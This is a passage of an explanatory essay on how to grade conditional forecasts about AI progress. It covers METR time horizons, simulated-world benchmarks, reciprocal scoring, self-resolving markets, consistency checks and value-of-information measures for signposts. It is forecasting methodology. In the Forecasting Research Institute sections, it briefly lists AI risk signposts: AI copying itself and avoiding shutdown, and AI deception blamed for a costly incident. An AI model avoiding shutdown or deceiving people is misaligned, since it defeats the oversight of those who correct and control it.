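A full month would be a generous allowance for the August pauses, since they covered only some kinds of training and not every developer stopped. The grader should estimate the lost time before looking at the horizon figures, or they will tend to raise the allowance until it covers the whole shortfall.

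Pauses are also more likely when progress is fast. OpenAI's pause followed an attack that weaker agents might not have managed. Suppose a capability has a 0.6 chance of arriving on time, and developers pause in half of the cases where it does and a tenth of those where it doesn't. If the grader voids the forecast whenever developers pause, the capability arrives on time in only 45% of the scored cases (0.30 / 0.66), and a forecaster who correctly said 0.6 would look overconfident.

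### A condition that METR may be unable to measure

METR's poll of its own staff depends on METR reporting a comparable number. That condition seemed almost certain to hold while models were well within the range of METR's tests. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

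"At least 16 hours" is comparable enough to resolve a forecast that the horizon will pass 12 hours, but not one that it will pass 30. If METR moves to harder tasks, the new figure may not be comparable, as its January change of tasks showed. If METR tested the same models on both sets of tasks, a grader could convert between the two sets of results.

The weighted rule can't score a forecast of 30 hours when METR reports only a lower bound, because the rule multiplies a score by a weight and the score can't be calculated without a usable horizon. In the poll, the same measurement determines both whether the condition holds and whether the forecast was right, so without a usable one the grader can't decide either.

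Voiding the forecasts would also favour people who expected slow progress. If METR reported no figures above 16 hours, a forecast that the horizon would stay below 16 hours could be scored only when it was correct. Treating "at least 16 hours" as a valid report fixes this, because the forecast can then be scored as wrong.

A and B's signpost may hit the same ceiling. In May 2026, the best 80% horizon was about 3 hours and the best 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, a ratio of more than five to one. If the ratio holds, a model with an 8-hour horizon at 80% reliability would have a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, far beyond what METR can measure well with its current tasks. METR might then decline to publish either figure, and X would fail because the models were too capable for the test to measure. A and B could guard against this by naming a second measure in advance and stating that a lower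 bound of 8 hours or more counts as X.

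## Giving credit for a conditional whose condition failed

If no 8-hour horizon appears, a grader has nothing to compare with the 0.9 that A and B both gave to "Y if X". Partial resolution can help when the condition nearly held, or when the forecast came from a formula that someone can rerun with corrected assumptions. Otherwise the grader needs a substitute for the missing observation. Researchers have tried replaying a simulated world with the condition imposed, comparing a forecast with other people's, and checking whether it contradicts the forecaster's other probabilities. All three methods produce a score even when X never occurs, but it isn't obvious what the score measures.

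### Replaying history in a game

A computer game can be rerun under different conditions, whereas 2027 can't be rerun with an 8-hour horizon. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, therefore used games to study counterfactual forecasts, or statements about what would have happened in different circumstances. Analysts make such statements when they review a failure and conclude, for example, that double-checking an assumption would have prevented it. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, IARPA's description of the programme, notes that there had been little research on whether such conclusions are accurate.

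Tetlock, who took part, explains in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock* why IARPA chose Civilization V, a strategy game about rival empires. Like real history, the game is complex, early events shape later ones, and chance plays a part, but researchers can also check claims about what would have happened, which they can't do with real history. Teams had to judge, for instance, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Tetlock warned that players had to be careful about applying real-world knowledge, because the game has its own logic.

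There is little public evidence of what FOCUS achieved. IARPA reports that hundreds of people made predictions in the simulations, and that the programme helped analysts work out how history would have differed "if actor X had instead done action Y". Its summary gives no accuracy figures, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or whether it extended beyond games. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021), a poster on IARPA-funded work, addressed the narrower problem of combining counterfactual forecasts from small teams. Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" to expect people who reason well in simulated worlds to do better in the actual one.

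### ForecastBench-Sim's paired worlds

More detailed results come from Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, who test forecasters on Freeciv, a free game modelled on the Civilization series. Computer players run all the civilizations. The method has four steps:

1. The game runs for 60 turns, and software describes the state of the world in a report. One example has about 300 lines of text and six maps.
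2. The forecaster reads the report and answers questions such as whether the Komi civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.
3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy. So far they have either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury.
4. The altered game continues, and the grader scores the forecasts for that world against what happens in it.

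Most published scores are for ordinary games without a change. Lee and colleagues put 4,655 yes-or-no questions from 11 worlds to 30 language models and report detailed results for nine. Average Brier scores for the nine ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. All nine read the reports well, scoring below 0.032 on questions about facts already in them. They had more difficulty predicting the future, and their average score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns. All nine are older than the leading models of late 2026.

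Ten people also tried 24 questions that asked for a number, such as a civilization's future treasury. Individuals had an average error of 0.171, where zero is perfect, and their combined forecast had an error of 0.154. Spreading the probability evenly over the five possible ranges would have given 0.152, so the group did no better than someone who hadn't read the report. Lee and colleagues treat this as a trial of the method because the group was small.

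A test of conditional forecasts compared two forecasts with the result in the altered world, one that ignored the change and one that accounted for it. Accounting for the change improved the forecasts of all nine models on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the switch to a republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the extra gold.

A separate test of Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't one of the nine, was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition and 0.165 with a sham condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues conclude that the content of the condition, and not just the word "if", affected the score. The result also suggests that a good record on ordinary forecasts may be a poor guide to accuracy on conditional ones, though this was a single small test.

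Replaying a world once gives only one outcome. Suppose that after the switch, Komi would pass 25 cities in 62 of 100 replays. A forecast of 0.6 is almost perfect, but on a single replay its Brier score is either 0.16 or 0.36. Lee and colleagues propose running the same starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring the forecast against the frequency. The penalty would then be (0.6 − 0.62)² = 0.0004. Forecasts of real events can't be tested this directly because the events can't be rerun.

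### From Freeciv to AI

The paired worlds test a different kind of claim from the one A and B made. Forcing a civilization to become a republic shows what the change causes, which matches the counterfactual reading of a conditional. A signpost forecast is about what follows when X happens without intervention. In Freeciv, the civilizations that become republics on their own might be those that were already growing fast. A forecaster could then, without contradiction, expect 70% of them to pass 25 cities but only 50% of the civilizations that researchers switch. To grade the signpost version, researchers would have to run many unaltered games and look at those in which a republic appeared. Lee and colleagues describe this option but did not include it in their first release.

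Skill at Freeciv also carries over only partly to forecasting real events. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores in the game and scores on ForecastBench, which uses real-world questions, was 0.43. This suggests that one ranking accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 at 150 turns. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Opus 4.5, and such a wide range of ability should make a correlation easier to find. Human experts on AI differ much less in ability. None of these figures involve conditional forecasts.

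Models are particularly weak at forecasting sudden disruptions. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, claims in its full title that more capable models "make worse forecasts when it matters most". In an example Lee and colleagues give from that analysis, about half of the treasuries ended below the models' 10th percentile at the two longest horizons, when only a tenth should have. An AI signpost is often meant to signal a break from the trend, so skill at extending trends may not help much in judging what follows it.

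*CivWorldBench* (2026), a later benchmark built on Freeciv, cautions that good results do not "validate policy recommendations for human societies". A more realistic simulation of the AI industry might not solve this problem, because its programmers would have to decide how much an 8-hour horizon speeds up research, which is what A and B were trying to forecast. Replaying the simulation would then test how well A and B had guessed the programmers' assumptions.

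### Scoring against another team

Other forecasters can also stand in for the missing outcome. In the method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose, an organizer recruits people with strong records and divides them into independent teams. Everyone forecasts the outcome as things stand, and again on the assumption that a given policy takes effect immediately while everything else stays the same. The organizer then scores each person by the squared distance between their forecast, f, and the other team's median, m:

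penalty = (f − m)²

If A's forecast is 0.9 and the other team's median is 0.7, A's penalty is 0.04. The grader can calculate this the same day, whether or not X happens.

The assumption of immediate action is meant to isolate the policy's effect. A government is more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so an ordinary conditional forecast could show more deaths with a mask mandate even if masks save lives. For a signpost, the grader should drop that assumption and ask both teams for P(Y if X), since that is the claim in dispute.

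The method depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Karger and colleagues show how forecasters could instead agree on a wrong answer. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling. Each answer is stable because nobody gains by changing theirs alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group always models carefully, and that careful modelling leads everyone to the same figure, only 500 million remains stable.

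Honesty is harder to guarantee for someone with an unusual view. In a model that Karger and colleagues adapt, forecasters care about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. The best report is

(α × own estimate + π × expected forecast of the others) / (α + π)

A forecaster who cares about both matching others and the truth should report their own estimate only if they expect the others to agree with them on average. Suppose forecaster A believes 0.9, expects the other team to say 0.6, and cares three times as much about matching as about the truth. A should report (0.9 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.675.

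Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy when the unusual view comes from private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. The forecaster can therefore use the article without expecting to lose points. Large teams don't help if everyone has read the same misleading article.

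The best evidence for the method is a randomized experiment with 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. Each person predicted ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the control group, prizes were awarded at random. The table shows median errors on a standardized scale.

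| Group | People | Error of the central forecast | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters, scored against outcomes | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Scoring people against the panel made their central forecasts about as accurate as scoring them against outcomes did, though their full sets of percentiles were slightly but significantly worse. This is an impressive result for short-term questions on which the panel was better than everyone else. It is weaker evidence for AI signposts, because nobody has a record of predicting what happens after an 8-hour horizon.

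### Two teams forecast the pandemic

Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions that nobody could resolve. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating American deaths from COVID-19 under 11 separate policies and two packages of policies. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. When the two teams' forecasts were combined, a mask mandate together with free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, which the forecasters expected to save over 40,000 lives, and a $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last.

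Some of this agreement was almost inevitable. The package included the stay-at-home order, so it could hardly save fewer lives than the order alone. Similarly, a ban on gatherings of more than ten people covers everything that a ban on gatherings of more than 50 does. The teams also drew on published models and news available to both.

Later research partly supports the ranking. It also found that contact tracing and bans on large gatherings were among the less effective measures, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the results differ partly because the forecasters were judging a stricter order than most places in the United States adopted.

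The forecasters also predicted deaths without any new policy, and those forecasts could be compared with events.

| Year | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | about 110,000 | just under 317,000 by 29 September |

The 2020 figure was within the forecasters' plausible range, close to their 75th percentile. The 2021 forecast was much worse, because deaths had reached almost three times the predicted total with three months left.

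One correct objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong. Suppose the other team's median for 2020 was 280,000, the same as the combined figure, which was too low by a large margin of 99,000 deaths. Someone who also said 280,000 gets no penalty under reciprocal scoring, while someone who correctly said 379,000 gets a penalty of 99² = 9,801, counting deaths in thousands. Scoring against the reported deaths instead would swap the two penalties.

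The teams' errors in the baseline don't prove that their estimates of the policies were wrong, since a model can be too optimistic about total deaths and still correctly rank masks above school closures. But the ranking isn't necessarily correct just because the teams agreed on it.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that agreement between teams may reflect "shared misconceptions", and that the problem is worse for counterfactual claims. They call scores based on such agreement a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict results that later become known. They also propose asking forecasters to predict the other team's answer to each long-term question. A signpost grader could ask for the same prediction with every "Y if X" forecast. When X happens, the grader could check whether the forecasters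 who were closer to their peers were also more accurate about Y. If so, peer scores would deserve some weight when X doesn't happen.

### Markets that settle on the last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a market that doesn't need an outcome. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report their own probability. After each report, the market has a fixed chance of closing. If that chance is 5%, the market collects 20 reports on average. The last report is then used in place of the outcome. The last few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one.

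If r is the final report, q is the forecaster's report and p is the report just before it, the payment is

r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

Moving the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 earns 0.17 if the final report is 0.8 and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4.

The last person is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because they have seen every earlier report and have information of their own. If A expected a better-informed person to settle on 0.7, A should already believe 0.7, so A's best guess about the final report is A's own belief. A might still try to mislead the last person with a false report. The flat fee removes this incentive for people near the end, and enough later information should outweigh a false report from anyone earlier.

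The market is better protected against lazy agreement than reciprocal scoring is. A forecaster who copies the previous forecast scores zero, because q and p are then equal. If everyone agreed without adding information, they would all score zero in the market but get perfect scores under reciprocal scoring.

The method offers less protection against an error that all the forecasters share. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium for rational forecasters who start from the same probabilities and whose evidence is independent given the true answer. Forecasters who all rely on the same flawed staff survey violate the independence assumption. For example, the survey could persuade them all that P(Y if X) is 0.9 when it is really 0.2.

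| Forecaster's move | Final report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.37 |
| From 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.15 |
| From 0.9 to 0.2 | 0.2 | +1.36 |

The person who spots the flaw does very well by persuading everyone but loses heavily if later forecasters ignore them. The market thus rewards people for reaching the eventual consensus early, whether or not it is right. In an ordinary market, the outcome would eventually show that a correct lone dissenter was right. Here, once X has failed to occur, no outcome can do that, though better arguments may still change people's minds.

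Srinivasan and colleagues rely on proofs for ideal forecasters, and they describe experiments on related methods as limited, with mixed results. Real forecasters may also not report their true beliefs when a score depends on their peers. Karger and colleagues surveyed participants anonymously after the COVID-19 exercise, and seven of the 19 respondents said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. The average difference was about 15%.

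### Betting against contradictory forecasts

A grader can also follow de Finetti and look for contradictions among a forecaster's probabilities, such as a P(X and Y) that differs from P(X) × P(Y if X).

Suppose someone gives X a probability of 0.6 and "Y if X" 0.9, but gives "X and Y" 0.4 instead of 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9). If they would bet at those prices, a trader could buy a $1 contract on "X and Y", sell a refundable contract on "Y if X", and sell nine-tenths of a contract on X. The table shows the trader's profit in cents.

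| Ending | Buy "X and Y" at 40 | Sell "Y if X" at 90 | Sell 0.9 of X at 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | +60 | −10 | −36 | +14 |
| X without Y | −40 | +90 | −36 | +14 |
| No X | −40 | 0 | +54 | +14 |

The trader makes 14 cents whatever happens, the difference between 0.54 and 0.40. A grader can therefore find the fault in these forecasts before either deadline, and even if X never occurs.

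*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of bet into a score. It measures a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee against an automatic market maker whose prices move as the trader bets. For the forecasts above, that profit is about 0.02. The paper counts a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, and giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election would yield roughly 0.01. The threshold allows for small differences because a language model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

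Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models from 2024 on ten consistency rules, asking each question separately. They drew questions with known answers from forecasting platforms and news articles so they could compare consistency with accuracy. For some rules, including the one for conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and Brier scores across forecasters was above 0.9. Consistency therefore looks like a good early sign of accuracy.

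The researchers tried to use this connection by building a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions between related questions. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the rules it targeted but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. The most likely explanation for the connection is that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, without one causing the other. A person can fake consistency even more easily, by multiplying 0.6 by 0.9 on a calculator. Consistency is therefore most informative when forecasters answer the questions separately and don't know that someone will compare the answers.

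Lee and colleagues suggest adding such checks to their simulated worlds by asking about the same outcome under several conditions. Researchers could then see whether models that avoid contradictions also predict the altered worlds better. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which will show whether their result holds over longer periods.

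### Consistent and wrong

Consistent forecasts can be badly wrong, and even much less accurate than contradictory ones. The last row of the table shows how much misjudging "Y if X" is expected to add to the Brier score. The forecast is not scored if X fails.

| | True probability | Consistent forecaster | Inconsistent forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y if X | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
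| X and Y | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Added Brier penalty | 0 | 0.294 | 0.0015 |

The second forecaster's figures imply 0.51 for "X and Y", not 0.40, so they fail the test, allowing a guaranteed profit of about 0.012. The second forecaster's forecast of "Y if X" is still far better.

The test is also least sensitive when X is unlikely, which is when a forecast of "Y if X" is most likely to go unscored. Suppose B gives X a probability of 0.1, "Y if X" 0.9, and "X and Y" 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 0.1 implies that "Y if X" should be only 0.5, but the trader's guaranteed profit is only about 0.006, so B passes. The earlier forecaster, who gave X a probability of 0.6, failed for a smaller gap, between 0.9 and 0.67.

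### What the grader can record

Good scores in a simulation are evidence of general skill. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, B would have to make about 1,000 conditional forecasts to get 100 that can be scored, so a faster test would be useful. Suppose a reader thinks A's 0.9 claims are equally likely to come true 90% of the time or 60% of the time, an average of 75%. If A then gets a simulation score that is three times as likely for a forecaster with the 90% rate as for one with the 60% rate, the average rises to 82.5%. The reader then has reason to trust all of A's untested claims slightly more, if skill in the simulation carries over to forecasting AI.

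A good peer score shows that A's 0.9 was close to what informed people believed at the time. The score should count for more if those people have done well on similar questions and relied on different evidence. Consistency shows only that A's probabilities fit together, which matters to anyone using them in a calculation.

Suppose the true chance of a doubling after an 8-hour horizon was 0.2. A's simulation score and consistency would not change, nor would A's peer score unless the peers had noticed something A missed. Using any of these scores to resolve the claim could also lead to contradictory grades. If A did well in Freeciv and B did badly, the grader would have to mark the same forecast of 0.9 as right for A and wrong for B. The grader should list such scores under the forecaster's name and leave the claim itself void.

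## Penalizing signposts that never fire

A void mark doesn't record why a signpost never fired. If no 8-hour horizon appears by the end of 2027, the event may have been unlikely, as B said. But the forecaster could also have chosen a horizon that no model could reach, METR could have stopped publishing horizons, or a developer could have denied that its system qualified. Applying the same penalty to every signpost that never fires would punish honest warnings about rare events along with evasions.

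| Why X never fired | Example | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| The event was rare | B gives X a 0.1 chance, and X doesn't happen | Scores P(X) and publishes how informative the signpost was |
| The threshold was out of reach | The forecaster asks for a 500-hour horizon | Does the same, and compares the threshold with lower ones |
| Someone withdrew or rewrote the measurement | METR stops publishing, or the forecaster changes 8 hours to 16 | Uses a substitute named in advance, and counts the forecaster's own rewriting as a miss |
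| An interested party decided | A developer rules that its research hasn't doubled in speed | Asks a named outside judge, and counts a refusal to cooperate against the developer |

When the event was rare or the threshold too high, everyone agrees that X didn't happen. The score for P(X) penalizes anyone who called X likely, but a forecaster can avoid the penalty by giving X a low probability. The grader therefore also needs to know whether the signpost was worth watching.

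### How informative a signpost is

The value of information is how much a forecaster expects to improve the forecast of Y by learning whether X happened. Before learning this, A gives Y a probability of 0.62 and expects a Brier penalty of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.236. Afterwards, A will say either 0.9 or 0.2, and expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.118. The signpost is therefore worth 0.118 to A. In general,

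expected Brier improvement = P(X) × (1 − P(X)) × [P(Y if X) − P(Y if not X)]²

The table keeps the two branches at 0.9 and 0.2 and changes only P(X).

| P(X) | Expected Brier improvement |
|---|---|
| 0.6 (forecaster A) | 0.118 |
| 0.3 | 0.103 |
| 0.1 (forecaster B) | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |

A signpost with a 1% chance of firing is worth about a twentieth as much as one with a 30% chance, even if the claim about Y is equally bold. The instructions to language models in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reflect both parts of the formula. Subquestions should have "high entropy", meaning their answers are not almost certainly true or false, and the answers must also help improve the final forecast. A coin toss meets the first standard but not the second, because its result provides no information about AI research.

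The formula also helps identify an unreachable threshold. Suppose A considers three possible horizons for the signpost, and the overall probability of Y stays at 0.62.

| Horizon required | P(X) | P(Y if X) | P(Y if not X) | Expected Brier improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.118 |
| 32 hours | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.014 |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 32 hours lets A make a more impressive claim, 98% instead of 90%, but removes almost nine-tenths of the signpost's value. The forecaster set the threshold too high if a lower one on the same scale would have been much more informative, but if no threshold would have done better, the event was simply rare.

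Forecasters shouldn't supply all the numbers for this calculation. B could raise the value of the signpost from 0.044 to 0.056 by claiming 0.99 instead of 0.9 for "Y if X", and the new number would probably never be tested. A grader can avoid this by using other people's median probabilities.

### The Conditional Trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in *Conditional Trees*, its 2024 report on finding informative questions about AI risk. Some people proposed signposts and others rated them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. It asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, then which events would change that probability most. It offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

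The interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance, but people still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely ones. The institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 questions, sometimes lowering thresholds or removing conditions that made the answer too predictable. Afterwards, they wondered whether the 10% minimum should have been higher.

Eight superforecasters gave quick ratings of all 75 questions. They then gave more careful forecasts on a selection, while 11 experts answered parts of the same survey. The institute measured value with the log score instead of the Brier score. If p is the overall probability of Y, c its probability if X happens and d its probability if X doesn't, the formula is

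value of information = P(X) × D(c, p) + P(not X) × D(d, p)

where D(a, p) = a × ln(a / p) + (1 − a) × ln[(1 − a) / (1 − p)]. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability has moved from the old one. It is also the log-score improvement the forecaster expects from replacing p with a. The institute divided the result by the value of being told Y itself, −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). On this scale, the 8-hour signpost is worth about 40% of the maximum to A and 17% to B.

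The extinction signposts scored much lower. The table shows the average probability of firing and the average share of the maximum value for seven questions with 2030 deadlines that both groups rated.

| Signpost | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: value | Experts: chance | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" | 16% | 3.55% | 37% | 1.26% |
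| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible | 39% | 1.37% | 25% | 0.18% |
| Investigators blame a costly incident on AI deception | 32% | 0.98% | 66% | 0.85% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 43% | 0.27% | 57% | 0.15% |
| An AI race develops between countries or companies | 39% | 0.26% | 38% | 0.37% |
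| AI buys over $1 million of goods a year by itself | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |

The Turing test question came from a forecasting platform and the other six from the interviews. In all, the superforecasters rated 13 interview questions and ten popular AI questions from platforms, mainly Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions with 2030 deadlines, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). For later deadlines they were 11 times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

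The ninefold result is less impressive than it sounds, because the institute used the quick ratings to choose most of the interview questions for the longer survey. It was largely comparing its best questions with popular platform questions not written to predict extinction. As a check, it also included two randomly chosen interview questions that had rated poorly. The one with a 2030 deadline, about AI buying goods, scored below most of the platform questions.

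The result also depends heavily on one superforecaster, who gave the administrative disempowerment only a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The institute's formula scored the signpost at 25% of the maximum for this forecaster. Without this person's forecast, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%, and the overall advantage for 2030 questions would shrink from nine times to about six. The squared-error formula would have scored the same forecast at only 5% of the maximum, so the choice of formula matters most for unlikely events.

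Nobody has tested whether these people would change their minds as they said they would. The institute warns that there is little evidence on the accuracy of conditional forecasts, or of any forecasts over several decades. So few people answered the main survey that none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the method of measuring informativeness than for any particular ranking of signposts.

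Seven of the superforecasters later judged four of the top signposts together. They would consider extinction 10.7 times as likely as before if all four fired and 0.3 times as likely if none did, so for this group, four unfired signposts would be important evidence.

### What would change minds about AI risk

In an earlier project, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for signposts that would settle a disagreement about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how the institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, debated and proposed "cruxes", short-term signposts that would change their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

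The debate changed the forecasts little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes with a 2030 deadline would, in expectation, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI capabilities were weak cruxes, though people often discuss them as signs of danger.

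Still, for at least half the people in each group, some signpost question was at least 5–10% as informative as knowing whether the catastrophe would happen. But the groups usually valued different questions. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems safe, and the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. The institute also points out that people who disagree strongly are unlikely to find a single question that would narrow their disagreement, since they would already disagree less if one existed. A grader therefore shouldn't mark down a signpost just because it fails to resolve a disagreement.

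One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried. If nobody found these capabilities by 2030, the concerned group would become less worried, because AI would have progressed for years without such a finding. The institute recorded what a negative result would mean before anyone knew the outcome.

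If a signpost requires every item on a list, one unusually hard item can stop it from firing even when the rest of the danger is real. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noted that, for models designed to run on specialized hardware, one requirement was much harder than the others and would take a team of human engineers to meet.

Forecasters also need to say in advance whether a signpost would raise or lower the risk, because otherwise they could claim to have expected either result. In the Conditional Trees study, experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely after an administrative disempowerment. But in the earlier project, the concerned group thought that warning shots that killed many people or caused great damage would lower the risk, mostly because society would respond. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the difference could come from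 the type of warning, or from chance, since only four to six experts answered each question in the later study.

### Measuring value from real changes in belief

The institute has since invited the public to forecast the most informative signposts. In August 2024, Metaculus opened a series with the extinction question, four signposts and four conditional pairs linking them. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the institute, continued the work in *CruxBench* with language models and market prices. *CruxBench* measures how far a market moves after a signpost resolves instead of asking people how much they would change their forecasts.

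The researchers gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, along with news articles from before a chosen 30-day period. Each model proposed one signpost per question that should resolve within that period. Another model decided when each signpost had resolved and what the answer was. The researchers then compared the market's average price over the 24 hours before the signpost resolved with its average over the 24 hours after.

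This method can't measure the value of a single signpost, because people observe only one branch. If no 8-hour horizon appears, a grader can see A's forecast fall to 0.2 but can't see how far it would have risen if one had appeared. But the average of the observed movements over many signposts is an unbiased estimate of the signposts' average value, if prices reflect beliefs and the signposts caused the movements.

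The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for moments chosen at random. Choosing the largest price movement in hindsight would have given 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing, so writing a clear question is much easier than writing an informative one. Still, when the researchers told other models how Opus 4.6's signposts had resolved, their average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

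One example is a market on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by 31 December. Opus 4.6's signpost was French police identifying or arresting a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's required them to arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The stricter signpost fired four days later, when charges were brought, but this was too late to be useful because traders had already adjusted, and the market moved by only 0.002 bits.

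Dai and colleagues give a signpost zero if nobody can resolve it. Dropping such signposts from the average would have rewarded models for writing vague ones. Zero is the lowest possible score here because value of information can't be negative, unlike in Brier scoring, where zero is perfect. Graders could likewise give zero to forecasters' signposts whose wording makes them impossible to resolve.

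The method suits events that happen on a particular day better than signposts that never fire. If a deadline approaches and no AI has reached an 8-hour horizon, forecasters should lower their estimates over many months. Comparing prices from the day before and the day after the deadline would miss most of that change, so a grader would have to compare prices from the start and end of the whole period.

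### Testing stated firing rates

A grader can check whether many signposts fire as often as the forecaster predicted. If a forecaster gives each of ten independent signposts a 30% chance, about three should fire. The chance that none does is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so ten failures would be strong evidence that the forecaster's probabilities were too high.

The test becomes weak when the stated probabilities are low. A grader needs nine independent signposts at 30%, 29 at 10% or 299 at 1% before the chance that none fires drops below 5%. A forecaster who gives every signpost a 1% chance can hardly fail this test, which is another reason to publish how informative the signposts were.

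Shared causes weaken it further. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each signpost has a 55% chance of firing if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, so its overall chance of firing is still 30%.

| How the ten signposts are related | Chance that none fires |
|---|---|
| Independent | 2.8% |
| Dependent on fast or slow progress | 30% |
| All dependent on a single event | 70% |

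Suppose a rival gave each signpost an independent 5% chance, and so a 60% chance that none of the ten would fire. Ten failures would then favour the rival by 21 to one if the first forecaster's signposts were independent, but by only two to one if they all depended on the speed of progress.

A forecaster could always appeal to shared causes after a run of failures. The grader can prevent this by asking at the start for the probability that none of the signposts will fire. A forecaster who thinks they share a cause might say 30% and get a log score of −1.20 if none fires. One who says 2.8% would get −3.57. Both forecasters gave the same ten probabilities, but the extra number lets the grader score their different claims about how the signposts are related.

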